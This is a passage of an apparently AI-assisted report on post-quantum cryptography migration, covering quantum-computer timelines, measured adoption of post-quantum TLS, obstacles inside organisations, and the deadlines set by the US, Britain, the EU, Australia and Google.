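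Valsorda's test also applies to the replacements. To save time, he advises against hybrids of ML-DSA and an older signature method, because they would help only if an ordinary computer broke ML-DSA before a CRQC arrived. In April, when he wrote this, he saw growing confidence in lattice methods. By December, AI had found a flaw in HAWK and a new, though impractical, quantum attack on structured lattices. Can anyone outside the field justifiably put the chance that an ordinary computer will break ML-DSA by 2030 below 1%? Valsorda could fairly answer that hybrid signatures would delay the migration and that delay carries the larger risk. But that answer compares two risks, and his bet as stated covers only one of them.

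The case for starting early is much easier to make for key establishment, because hybrids are simple to build, the new methods are fast, and any delay leaves more recorded traffic open to later decryption.

### The factoring record

Some cryptographers think the threat is overblown, and point to the small numbers that quantum computers have factored so far. *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) lists three serious attempts with Shor's algorithm: 15 in 2001, 21 in 2012 and 35 in 2019. The third failed, and the first two used a shortened circuit that its designers could draw up only because they already knew the factors. Gutmann and Neuhaus matched the record with a dog that barked three times, since 3 is a factor of both 15 and 21.

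The quantum factorizations of larger numbers reported in the news relied on tricks. In one paper, researchers claimed to have factored RSA-2048 numbers on a quantum machine, but they had chosen numbers whose two factors differed by only 2 or 6, much closer than in any real RSA key. Such a number is easy to factor because it lies just below a perfect square. For example, 143 + 1 = 144 = 12², so the factors of 143 are 12 − 1 = 11 and 12 + 1 = 13. If the factors differ by 6, adding 9 instead of 1 gives a perfect square. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program that factors all ten published numbers this way, and calculated that a VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, would need about 16.5 seconds for each.

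The sceptics are right about the record of quantum factoring, and their paper is a good reason to ignore most announcements of it. But the record may not help us estimate *z*. Aaronson (2026), in *Before we start on quantum*, compares the sceptics to someone who dismissed the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion. A bomb needs a critical mass, and less material than that produces no nuclear explosion at all.

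Factoring has a similar threshold. Without error correction, errors ruin the calculation after a few thousand steps, so even a much better machine can factor only very small numbers. Once error correction works at scale, the same design can run for billions of steps, and engineers then have to build more of it. The record would therefore stay close to 21 for most of a successful programme, and permanently if the programme failed. Aaronson's comparisons all come from projects that succeeded, so they show that a flat record is no evidence against a CRQC, but they give no reason to expect one.

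A better objection is that error correction might stop working in machines beyond a certain size. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long doubted that large quantum computers are possible, and the computer scientist Leonid Levin told Aaronson in 2026 that he still considered them a hoax. Aaronson replies that experiments with about a hundred qubits and a thousand operations have shown no unexpected kind of error.

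Gidney expects quantum computers to work, but he thinks this proves less than it seems to. In a comment on Aaronson's post of December 2025, he pointed to a Google experiment in which a full error-correcting code still failed about once in a thousand rounds. Simpler tests on the same kind of hardware had revealed rare bursts of errors, probably from events such as cosmic rays, about once in a million rounds. In the full code, ordinary errors would have hidden these bursts, and they could hide other unexpected problems too. Engineers have since reduced the bursts to about one in 10 billion rounds. Gidney's attack on RSA needs an error rate of no more than about one in 10¹⁵ rounds for each logical qubit. He will consider the sceptics refuted when logical operations fail only about once in a trillion times, and he gives this a better than 90% chance of happening before 2030. Progress towards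 that figure is a far better guide to *z* than the next number factored after 21.

### How sure a sceptic would have to be

Waiting might be unwise even if the sceptics are right. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that large quantum computers are impossible, but otherwise accepts the survey, their estimate of the chance of a CRQC within ten years falls from between 28% and 49% to between 14% and 25%. For someone who is 90% sure they are impossible, the chance is still 3% to 5%. A sceptic would have to be 96% to 98% sure to bring it below 1%. These calculations favour the sceptics, because the experts in the survey had presumably already allowed for some chance of failure.

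For long-lived secrets, this mostly settles when to start. A message that an eavesdropper records today and that must stay secret for ten years has a 28% chance of exposure on the survey's low reading, not counting the time migration takes. An organisation that finds that risk too high is already late, whether the machine is more likely to arrive in 2030 or in 2040. The date matters more for signatures. If a CRQC comes in 2030, Valsorda is right to accept large signatures and not redesign protocols around them. Engineers would have time for that redesign if it comes in 2040, and could also see whether ML-DSA survives a few more years of attack by AI.

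## Why most organisations have been slow to migrate

More than half of web traffic now uses post-quantum key establishment because a handful of browser makers and network operators changed their default settings. Among websites whose owners manage their own encryption, fewer than one in ten has switched.

### Uptake by layer

Browsers and web servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. At the start of a connection, they agree on a secret key, and the server presents a signed certificate to prove that it belongs to the site. Researchers can find out which methods a server uses for both steps by connecting to it.

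The highest figures come from Cloudflare, whose network relays traffic between visitors and many websites. In the third quarter of 2026, 57.3% of the requests it handled used post-quantum key establishment, up from 32.0% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*. Those figures include bots. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 57.3% for human traffic alone, so one of the two sources has probably mislabelled the figure. Cloudflare put the share for human traffic at 52% in 2025.

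The share of websites is a little lower. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested connections to a million popular sites from 11 places worldwide in three rounds. Of the 684,494 sites that completed a connection every time, 31% used a post-quantum method in July 2025, 47% in November 2025 and 49% in March 2026. About 135,000 other sites responded but failed to establish a connection, mostly because they lacked TLS 1.3, the version that post-quantum methods require. Counting them would lower the March 2026 figure to about 41%.

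Two other teams looked beyond popular websites. Loizou and Ghadafi tested the websites and email servers of 4,665 British organisations for *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026). Haque's team at the security-rating company Bitsight tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven services, including directory servers, which hold a company's staff accounts, and remote desktop, which lets employees control an office computer from elsewhere.

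| What researchers measured | Date | Share with post-quantum key establishment |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Cloudflare | July to September 2026 | 57.3% |
| Popular websites | March 2026 | 49% |
| British organisations' websites | June 2026 | 44.0% |
| British organisations' email servers | June 2026 | 6.4% |
| Web servers, by internet address | 2026 | 9.1% |
| Directory servers | 2026 | 7.4% |
| Remote desktop servers | 2026 | 0.01% (1 of 8,602) |

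Researchers find much more support for post-quantum key establishment when they look websites up by name, because the name often leads to a machine belonging to Cloudflare or a similar company. The site's own computer, called the origin server, sits behind that machine, and traffic between the two also crosses the internet. Only 7.4% of the origin servers that Cloudflare scans support post-quantum key establishment. A request counted as protected may therefore use an older method between the two machines, where an eavesdropper can record it.

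Wickramasinghe's team found no post-quantum signatures on certificates, and neither did Loizou and Ghadafi. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (Dubey and Varshney, 2026) also found none across more than 32,000 domains, where 56.9% of certificates relied on RSA and 43.1% on elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right that the discovery of December 2026 threatens 256-bit curves, attackers might be able to forge many of the elliptic-curve certificates without a quantum computer.

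These scans can't reach a company's internal network or the controllers in an electricity substation. The nearest substitutes are directory and remote desktop servers, which companies use for internal work but sometimes expose to the internet. The figures for these servers suggest that uptake inside companies is very low.

### Changing a default

TLS made the first layer easy to change. The browser sends a list of the methods it accepts and the server picks one, so either side can add a new method without waiting for the other. Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key establishment in October 2022, almost two years before NIST finished its standard. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that use grew once the major browsers also switched it on by default. Browsers usually update themselves, so most users did not have to do anything.

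They also did not notice a difference. Wickramasinghe and colleagues timed connections to 328,290 sites with the old method and with the hybrid that adds ML-KEM to it. The hybrid sent 1,176 more bytes in one direction and 1,088 more in the other, but the median difference in connection time was zero.

Most website owners played no active part in the switch to post-quantum encryption. About 110,000 of the sites in the study switched between July and November 2025, but fewer than 13,000 did in the next four months. The initial jump probably came from a few large operators changing a setting rather than from thousands of separate decisions. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute 94% of the post-quantum sites to providers that manage encryption for their customers.

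Loizou and Ghadafi compared how well an organisation's sector and its provider predict whether its website has switched. Given one site that had switched and one that had not, a model using only their sectors identified the switched site about 57% of the time, little better than chance, while a model using only their providers did so about 96% of the time.

For email, a single company could change the whole picture. Google ran the mail servers of 242 of the British organisations, and all 242 supported post-quantum key establishment. Microsoft ran those of 1,714, and none did. If Microsoft switched it on for all of them, the share of organisations with post-quantum email would rise from 6.4% to

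(246 + 1,714) ÷ 3,858 ≈ 51%.

The sample is not random, because Loizou and Ghadafi took the first 500 suitable companies that a business database returned for each commercial sector. The contrast between Google and Microsoft is too large for the sampling method to matter much.

Certificates are harder to change because more parties have to act. A certificate authority has to issue the new kind, public logs have to record it, and browsers have to trust it. Dubey and Varshney report that all of this is still under development.

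Size is another obstacle. A typical web connection carries five signatures and two public keys. With elliptic curves, each takes about 64 bytes, or 448 bytes in all. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, they take

5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes,

so the increase is about six times what post-quantum key establishment adds. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* argues for using ML-DSA anyway while NIST examines shorter signatures. Cloudflare's service for looking up internet addresses already accepts ML-DSA signatures. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found a similar split in products on sale. Key establishment was shipping and signatures lagged, according to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*.

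### Surveys of readiness

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 2,600 people in 2025. It reported that 62% worried that quantum computers would break internet encryption before browsers and websites had fully switched. But 41% said their organisation had no plans to address quantum computing, according to ChannelLife New Zealand, which also reported that 44% had not heard of NIST's post-quantum standards and 7% claimed to understand them well. Since ISACA's members work in the field, awareness elsewhere is probably lower.

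The poll is best known for the bleaker number in Security Magazine's headline, *95% of Organizations Have No Quantum Computing Roadmap* (2025). That number seems to combine 37% who said their organisation had not discussed the matter, 19% who had discussed it without making plans, 24% who did not know, and 15% who had put it on a long-term roadmap. A fairer summary would be that about 5% had a definite strategy.

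Most of the newer surveys come from companies that sell migration products and benefit from alarming results. DigiCert found in 2025 that 69% of organisations recognised the risk but only 5% had deployed quantum-safe encryption (Jančiūtė, *Navigating the Governance Aspects of the PQC Transition*, 2026). The 5% is believable, because Haque's team found post-quantum support on at least one scanned address at 308 of 4,636 organisations, or 6.6%. In DigiCert's 2026 survey, most leaders expected deployment across their organisation to take three to five years, and they named the complexity of old systems as the main barrier (IT Security Guru, 2026).

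Two other vendors asked about earlier stages of the migration. Axiad found that nearly half of large companies had nobody leading it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration*). Sectigo reported that 38% of respondents had fully assessed their exposure, compared with 14% in 2025, but the two samples differ, so the rise may not be real (Ivezic, 2026, *State of Crypto Agility 2026*). The 38% may also be too high. US agencies are under orders to inventory their cryptography, yet experts on a panel said that many could not state with confidence which cryptography protects their systems (FedTech, 2026, *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

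### From inventory to replacement

A migration begins with an inventory of every place where an organisation uses public-key cryptography. Software can do part of this, but even for a small installation the list can run to tens of thousands of components. Gaps in the inventory tend to be in old systems and in products that a supplier controls. Kerner (2026) describes this problem in *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change*. Rosa Underwood of the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US agencies, told GovCIO Media & Research that agencies' readiness ranged from unprepared to partially prepared.

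The organisation then ranks what it has found. Connections that carry long-lived secrets go near the top, as do devices whose built-in keys are hard to replace.

After that, most organisations have to wait for their suppliers. A hospital's suppliers write the encryption in its scanners and email, so the hospital can only ask them for upgrades and require quantum-resistant encryption in new contracts. Underwood's agency has begun to do this for the government.

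When an upgrade arrives, engineers check that the new version still works with every system it exchanges data with, and that older equipment does not reject the longer messages. Such rejections are rare on the public web, where fewer than 100 of the million sites that Wickramasinghe's team tried returned errors of the kind that longer messages might cause. US agencies also need cryptographic modules that an accredited laboratory has tested and NIST has certified.

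Engineers also have to replace encryption in two steps, first switching on the new method alongside the old one and later switching the old one off. In between, anyone who connects with outdated software still sends traffic that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could decrypt. Some devices can't run the new method at all, so their owners have to buy new ones.

In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating the US government's priority systems from 2025 to 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars, excluding national security systems. The federal Y2K repair outside the Defense Department cost a similar amount: $4.8 billion, or about $9 billion in 2024 prices. The migration could easily cost more than estimated, because agencies had not finished their inventories when the White House made the estimate. The expected Y2K bill tripled as agencies found more work. In *Execution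 of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Vought (2026) told agency heads that an executive order of June 2026 had sped up the migration, which leaves them fewer years to do the same work.

### Systems that must change together

More money or staff can speed up only some of these steps. Loebenberger, Hirsch and colleagues explain why with a simple model in *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (2024). They draw an arrow from one component to another if the first cannot migrate before the second. Components that depend on each other, directly or through a chain, form a cluster and have to migrate at the same time. The organisation migrates every cluster that does not depend on another unmigrated cluster, then repeats the process with those that remain.

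Suppose a hospital's system has six components. The records server needs a new cryptographic library, and the ward monitors need new firmware from their manufacturer. The server and monitors each have only one built-in method for communicating with each other, so they must switch at the same time. The patient portal and the backup system connect to the records server and can switch only after it has. The times below are invented.

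| Cluster | Waits for | Months of work | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Nothing | 3 | Month 3 |
| Monitor firmware | Nothing | 18 | Month 18 |
| Records server and ward monitors | Library and firmware | 6 | Month 24 |
| Patient portal | Records server | 2 | Month 26 |
| Backup system | Records server | 3 | Month 27 |

The six components form five clusters, which the hospital migrates in three rounds. Even if it doubled its staff and halved the time for everything except the firmware, it would not finish until the middle of month 23, because it has to wait 18 months for the manufacturer.

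A server that can use the old and new methods side by side helps more, because it no longer has to wait for the monitors. If four of the six months of joint work are for the server and two are for the monitors, the server finishes in month 7, the portal in month 9, the backup system in month 10 and the monitors in month 20. Most of the hospital's data is safe more than a year earlier, without extra staff, though the server has to keep accepting the old method until the monitors are ready. TLS works this way, so browsers and websites did not have to switch on the same day.

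Loebenberger and colleagues also applied the model to GitLab, a platform for developing software. They counted 19 components in eight clusters, and the longest chain inside the system had four. Most of GitLab's connections can negotiate a cryptographic method, so its engineers can upgrade them one at a time.

Larger systems could have much longer chains. For a project with 1,000 components, the model predicts about 145 clusters of around seven components each, with at least 21 to 32 rounds of work. The model assumes that dependencies arise at random, which they don't in a real company, so these numbers are only illustrative. Power grids look like one of the harder cases. A control room connects to substations, remotely controlled breakers on poles and smart meters in homes, and each substation contains its own network of controllers and sensors. Much of this equipment stays in service for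 decades, and a device whose encryption method can't be changed can delay the migration of everything that has to communicate with it.

### Whether the missing date causes the delay

Of the British websites on Cloudflare's network, 95% had post-quantum support, compared with only 1.4% of those on Akamai's, another large network. The lack of a deadline, which people often blame for the slow pace, can't explain this difference, because the date of a CRQC is equally unknown to everyone. It might explain why so few organisations have acted on their own.

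A rough comparison suggests that national targets several years away have had almost no effect on uptake. By March 2026, average uptake was 32% among sites in places that aim to finish by 2030 or 2031, compared with 46% in places with later targets. Most of that gap disappears once hosting is taken into account. Among sites whose owners manage their own encryption, Wickramasinghe and colleagues found uptake of 9.6% in the group with early targets and 8.4% in the other. However, most of these targets are only advice to ordinary website owners, and Y2K suggests that the effect may come late. In the summer of 1996, less than four years before an exact deadline, only about a third of organisations were making reasonable progress.

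The slow adoption of TLS 1.3 suggests that much of the delay has little to do with quantum computers. TLS 1.3 came out in 2018, and adopting it required no forecast and no new kind of mathematics. Yet Haque's team found that 43% of the servers that answered, across all seven services, did not support it. On Cloudflare's network, about 94% of web traffic used TLS 1.3 or a newer protocol built on it. The gap between big networks and everyone else therefore existed before post-quantum cryptography, and many organisations are slow to upgrade software that works.

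The late standards clearly held organisations back before August 2024, but they explain less of the delay since then. NIST published its signature standards on the same day as ML-KEM, yet adoption of post-quantum signatures is still at zero. The size of the signatures and the number of parties involved explain that better. Neither can explain why so few email servers have post-quantum key establishment, which needs no new signatures.

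A queue for certification may well delay migration, but mainly for governments and their contractors. Private companies can migrate their web servers without NIST's approval, and few have done so. Dependence on suppliers has the strongest evidence, because an organisation's provider predicts its uptake well. But it doesn't explain why some suppliers migrated before others. Google and Microsoft faced the same unknown date and had the same standards, and only one of them had switched its mail servers.

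Organisations that run their own servers have probably been slow mainly because migrating brings no visible benefit. Many of them could upgrade without waiting for a supplier to develop anything, because OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library, has included ML-KEM since version 3.5. But the upgrade takes work and carries some risk, and neither customers nor managers can see any difference afterwards. The unknown deadline makes this worse, because nobody can say when the benefit will begin.

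Managers say that regulation would prompt them to act. In a 2023 survey by Germany's cybersecurity agency and the consulting firm KPMG, 96% of participants said that regulation would encourage investment in quantum-safe cryptography, Jančiūtė reports. Executives interviewed for the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline 2025*, most of them in finance, said that clear directives from regulators would trigger immediate action. These are statements of intent, and regulations bring penalties as well as deadlines, so the answers don't show that the deadlines themselves would prompt organisations to act.

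The December 2026 announcement allows a better test, because it made the danger look closer without changing the standards, the size of signatures or the products on sale. If researchers repeat the scan of the same 684,494 sites in spring 2027 and find a jump in migration among sites that owners manage themselves, a lack of urgency explains much of the earlier delay. If only the sites run by big providers have moved, dependence on suppliers will look more important. To measure the effect of certification, researchers could compare when suppliers finished their products, when they received certificates and when customers installed the products.

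A hosting company could test the effect of a deadline by giving all its customers the same migration instructions, but telling only a randomly chosen half the day on which it will switch off the old methods.

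## How governments and companies set migration dates

Because nobody knows when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) will arrive, governments set deadlines by estimating how long migration takes and deciding which systems can't wait that long. They then write the resulting years into rules about what agencies may use and buy.

### The 2035 goal

President Biden set the first overall US date in May 2022, in National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), NIST's draft plan for retiring the old algorithms, quotes the memorandum's goal as "mitigating as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035". In the mailing-list discussion that followed NIST's request for comments on the draft (Moody, 2024), Daniel Bernstein quoted another of the memorandum's aims, to move as many systems as possible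 off vulnerable cryptography within a decade of the first standards. NIST published those in August 2024, so the decade ends in August 2034. The 2035 goal therefore looks like an allowance of about ten years for the work after the replacements were ready.

Ten years is tight, judging by past migrations. Moody and colleagues say that new cryptography has historically taken 10 to 20 years to get from a standard into most systems, which in this case means between 2034 and 2044. This migration is the largest so far, and it would have to be one of the quickest to meet the government's goal.

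Setting any date also means accepting some risk that a code-breaking quantum computer arrives first, though the goal includes no figure for that risk. Based on Mosca and Piani's survey, a system that migrates in the last months of 2035 has roughly a 28% to 49% chance of being too late. The risk is higher if its data must stay secret for years afterward.

### "Deprecated" and "disallowed"

NIST turns a goal into a rule by changing an algorithm's approval status, which determines whether federal agencies may use it. The draft defines four statuses.

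| Status | What an agency may do with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use it as NIST's guidance describes |
| Deprecated | Use it after examining the risk and deciding to accept it |
| Disallowed | Stop using it for the stated purpose |
| Legacy use | Use it only on data it already protects, for example to decrypt an old file |

Agencies have to replace an algorithm only once it is "disallowed." Ivezic (2024), in *NIST IR 8547*, took "deprecated" to mean that agencies should not use the algorithm in new systems, but under the definition, the data owner makes that decision.

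The draft would give agencies more time to replace some old keys. NIST had planned to disallow public-key methods with 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, on 1 January 2031. Breaking such a method takes an ordinary computer about 2¹¹² steps. The draft would only deprecate these methods then, and disallow them with the rest after 2035. NIST reasoned that agencies would be moving to post-quantum methods in those years anyway. An agency that had to give up RSA-2048 in 2031 might upgrade to RSA-3072 first and then have to migrate again.

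RSA-3072 and the common elliptic curves would have stayed fully acceptable until 2035. This made little sense against a quantum attacker, because lengthening an RSA key from 2,048 to 3,072 bits makes Shor's algorithm take only a few times as many steps. Mike Gardiner, one of the first to reply to Moody, thought it odd to treat a method as acceptable a few months before banning it, and suggested deprecating all the methods in 2030 or 2033. The final report, published on 27 October 2026, does this by deprecating RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

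In other replies, Bernstein wanted a much faster timetable for abandoning elliptic curves on their own, while still allowing them in hybrids. Mike Ounsworth, who works on internet standards, pointed out that the draft gave NIST no way to bring the dates forward if quantum computers improved faster than expected. John Mattsson of the telecoms company Ericsson welcomed a clear date but worried that finishing by 2035 would force companies to put the first available implementations into production. Many of those had serious bugs, he wrote, so he expected most industries to use hybrids to avoid a bug in the new method exposing everything.

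NIST's Andrew Regenscheid replied that the ban would not cover hybrids that include an approved post-quantum method. Even so, when one of a hybrid's methods loses approval, the hybrid can stop qualifying for reasons unrelated to its security. A hybrid produces two secrets, joins them end to end and derives the key from the result. Under NIST's existing rule, the first secret had to come from an approved method. One hybrid for web connections put the elliptic-curve secret first, because certified versions of that curve were easier to find. Darren Johnson of Thales, which makes security equipment, asked whether that hybrid would stop qualifying in 2035, when the curve loses its approval but ML-KEM, the other half, keeps it. Russ Housley objected that this would force everyone to change working products just to swap the order of the two secrets.

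NIST's report is only guidance, as the security vendor Encryption Consulting points out. A separate NIST publication, SP 800-131A, sets the formal status of each algorithm, and as of mid-2026 its latest final version was still from 2019.

### Purchasing rules and certificates

The NSA set the first hard deadline. All new purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). These systems handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. CipherWatch also claims in its headline that migration is now mandatory for enterprises, but this is true only for those that sell to national security buyers.

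Civilian agencies have a looser version of the same rule. A June 2025 executive order required a list of product categories in which agencies should buy only products with post-quantum cryptography, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Vought, the budget director, has since told agencies to include post-quantum cryptography in their requirements for any product in those categories.

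A purchasing rule gives suppliers a stronger reason to comply than a goal does, because a supplier that isn't ready loses the sale. But the rule works only as fast as agencies replace their equipment. A router bought in December 2026 and kept for ten years will still be running in December 2036, almost ten years after the rule took effect.

Certification can also delay purchases, because a supplier with a finished post-quantum product may still have to wait for a laboratory to test it. Older certificates are expiring at the same time. According to Encryption Consulting, NIST was due to move all certificates issued under its previous testing standard to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Suppliers are therefore renewing certificates for existing products while they seek approval for new ones, and the same laboratories have to test both.

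### Executive Order 14412

On 22 June 2026, President Trump brought forward the migration date for the most sensitive civilian systems. His order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), covers high value assets and high impact systems. High value assets are information and systems that agencies have designated as especially important under an existing OMB programme. High impact systems are those for which the government rates the damage from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as "high". Both must use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The order excludes national security systems because the NSA oversees those separately.

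The order also gave each agency 30 days to name a migration lead, who reports to its chief information officer and is responsible for the inventory and the plan. NIST has 180 days to speed up the testing of cryptographic modules and to start a trial migration of some of its own systems, which it must finish by the end of 2027. The head of the NSA must report to the president every year on the national security systems.

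The order does not itself require contractors or operators of critical infrastructure to migrate, although the law firm Cooley describes both as "squarely in scope" in *Quantum Computing EOs Create Immediate Compliance Deadlines, New Federal Partnership Opportunities*. For infrastructure operators, the order only tells agencies to help them draw up plans. For contractors, it asks the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose, by 19 December 2026, a rule requiring them to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. That requirement would take effect only if the council adopted the rule.

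Vought's memorandum M-26-15, issued two days after the order, supplied the details the order left out. It repeats the wording of NSM-10 but changes the deadline, directing agencies to remove as much quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030. It also adds to the list of priority systems any others that hold highly sensitive data or that an agency considers particularly vulnerable. Agencies are supposed to include systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, which could add a great many. All remaining systems have until 2035, though that date depends on a risk assessment and on whether suitable products are on sale.

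| Date | What must happen | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases are quantum-resistant | National security systems |
| 2 January 2030 | Systems support TLS 1.3 | Civilian agencies |
| 31 December 2030 | Key establishment is post-quantum | Priority civilian systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Signatures are post-quantum | Priority civilian systems |
| 2035 | Migration is complete | Remaining civilian systems |

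The deadline for TLS 1.3 is inconveniently late, because web connections need that version before they can use post-quantum key establishment. An agency that waited until the deadline to adopt TLS 1.3 would have less than a year to deploy post-quantum key establishment.

Vought gave agencies until 22 October 2026, 120 days, to submit migration plans that followed NIST's report, but NIST published the final version five days after that deadline. Agencies therefore had to base their plans on the 2024 draft, in which RSA-3072 and the common elliptic curves were still acceptable until 2035.

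The final version, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), supports both the order and the memorandum and keeps 2035 as the last year for the old algorithms. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) explains that the five years between deprecation in 2030 and the ban are meant for lower-risk systems and older technology. 2030 is therefore the last year for old key establishment in a high value asset, but the owner of an ordinary system may keep using it through 2035 by accepting the risk.

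NIST wrote that the deadlines for sensitive systems "leave little margin" (reported in Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). This seems to be an understatement, because the end of 2030 is six years and four months after the first standards, and NIST estimates that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). However, the order covers only part of the government's systems, which an agency can migrate much sooner than all of them.

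### Britain, the EU and Australia

Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have milestones between 2028 and 2030 for protecting critical government systems, according to Coker. These milestones are hard to compare because they may mark the end of planning in one country and the end of migration in another. The timetables that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the EU's member states and the Australian Signals Directorate had published by the end of 2025 show this difference.

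| | Plans and first steps | Most urgent systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| EU | End of 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
| Australia | End of 2026 | Work begins by the end of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | October 2026 | End of 2030 and end of 2031 | 2035 |

Australia aims to migrate all its systems by about the time the others finish their most urgent ones. Officials there read the same research as those elsewhere, and any forecast of a CRQC applies to every country, so the five-year gap must come from different judgments about how much risk to accept and how fast organisations can move. Australia buys most of its technology from abroad, so whether it can meet its date depends largely on suppliers whose bigger customers have until 2035.

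The British and EU timetables are guidance for most organisations, which face no penalty for missing a date. Coker notes that governments generally also encourage other sectors to follow, but most private companies have had nothing stronger than that.

### Google's target of 2029

Google announced a 2029 target for its own migration in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, citing progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and lower estimates of how large a machine needs to be to factor RSA numbers. These reasons all concern the threat, whereas the 2035 goal seems to have come mostly from how long the work would take. Google gave no probability or expected date for a CRQC, so outsiders can't tell how it got from those reasons to 2029.

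Google now also puts authentication first, which mainly means replacing signatures, and advises other engineering teams to do the same. The US order sets its deadline for signatures a year after the one for key establishment. Both approaches can be sensible because Google and the agencies are at different stages. Google's browser and mail servers already use post-quantum key establishment, so most of its remaining work is on signatures, and it is adding ML-DSA to Android 17. Most agencies still have to worry that traffic recorded now could be decrypted later.

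Google builds quantum computers, so it probably knows more about their progress than most governments do. It also sells post-quantum products to its cloud customers, and says it hopes its target date will give the rest of the industry a sense of urgency. The target therefore serves partly as advertising, though meeting it would be expensive.

Coker reports that Cloudflare and Microsoft have set the same year for full migration. Companies like these can commit to an early date more easily than a government department can, because they write much of their own software. They can also abandon the date more easily, as Google could, since it did not define what would count as finished and nobody can fine it for being late.

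### How credible the dates are

Official migration dates have already moved both later and earlier. NIST extended the deadline for RSA-2048 by five years because an earlier ban would have made the migration harder. The White House then made the deadline for sensitive systems about four or five years earlier, citing the danger that adversaries were recording traffic. A supplier can therefore reasonably expect the dates to move again, and might wait to see which way.

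The American deadlines also fall after the people who set them will have left office, so officials may be tempted to leave the work to their successors, as Y2K managers were. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost two years before the first of the order's two main dates, and his successor could revoke the order with a signature. It is somewhat reassuring that NSM-10's 2035 goal survived a change of president and party.

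The order sets no penalty for agencies that are late and gives nobody the right to sue. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency can say that Congress did not give it the money. Neither the order nor M-26-15 requires agencies to publish their progress, although OMB says it will assess that progress. Congress could easily require publication, and public grades like those of the Y2K years would probably do more than changing the date again.

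Agencies can also meet the deadline without doing all the work, because they decide themselves which of their systems are high value or high impact. Any system they take off that list does not have to be migrated until 2035. Some managers shortened their Y2K lists in the same way. Auditors should therefore check the percentage completed and also compare the June 2026 lists with those of December 2030.

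The main reason to take the dates seriously is their effect on suppliers. A company that makes network equipment would have to spend a lot more to build separate versions for Australia, the NSA and everybody else, so it has a reason to meet the earliest date that matters to a large customer and sell the same product to all of them. If enough suppliers do this, post-quantum products will be on sale when agencies need them, and the dates will become realistic partly because suppliers believed in them. Mattsson's message is a small piece of evidence that this can happen. He expected the 2035 date to end a long argument inside Ericsson about whether to use hybrids, even though the date was only in a draft and carried no penalty.

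### Whether agencies have spent more

There is much less evidence that dates have changed spending. The $7.1 billion estimate for the government's migration comes from a report that OMB (2024) was legally required to send to Congress. OMB described its estimates as rough, and they cover what agencies may need, not what they have budgeted or spent.

GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) examined the inventories, funding assessments and plans of 24 large agencies and found that none had fully carried out three basic steps of preparation. The causes included a shortage of people who understood cryptography and the lack of a process for estimating what the migration would cost. The report, published in October 2026, is the public version of a restricted one from September 2025, so it can't show whether the new order has made a difference. It does show that more than three years after NSM-10, a goal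 for 2035 had not got agencies to budget for the migration.

The plans due in October 2026 had to include estimates of the money and staff needed. The first presidential budget that could use these estimates is for fiscal year 2028, due in early 2027. If the order is working, agencies with many high value assets should request noticeably more than before, and more than agencies with few.

Even a clear rise in funding requests would be hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI made their December announcement about six weeks after the plans were due, and the NSA urged faster migration in the same week. An agency that asks for more money in 2027 may be responding to the 2030 deadline or just acting out of fear.

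## Acting on a date or on a sign of danger

The American deadlines of 2030, 2031 and 2035 are calendar mandates, which require organisations to finish by a set date however the threat develops. A capability trigger instead requires them to act once someone observes a specified technical capability, such as a quantum computer breaking a small elliptic curve. Triggers look attractive when nobody knows when the danger will arrive, because an organisation that waits for the sign spends nothing on a danger that never comes.

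### How much warning a trigger needs

Let *W* be the time from the sign to the first harm, and *R* the time an organisation needs after the sign to finish migrating. Waiting for the sign is safe if the sign is public and

*W* ≥ *R*.

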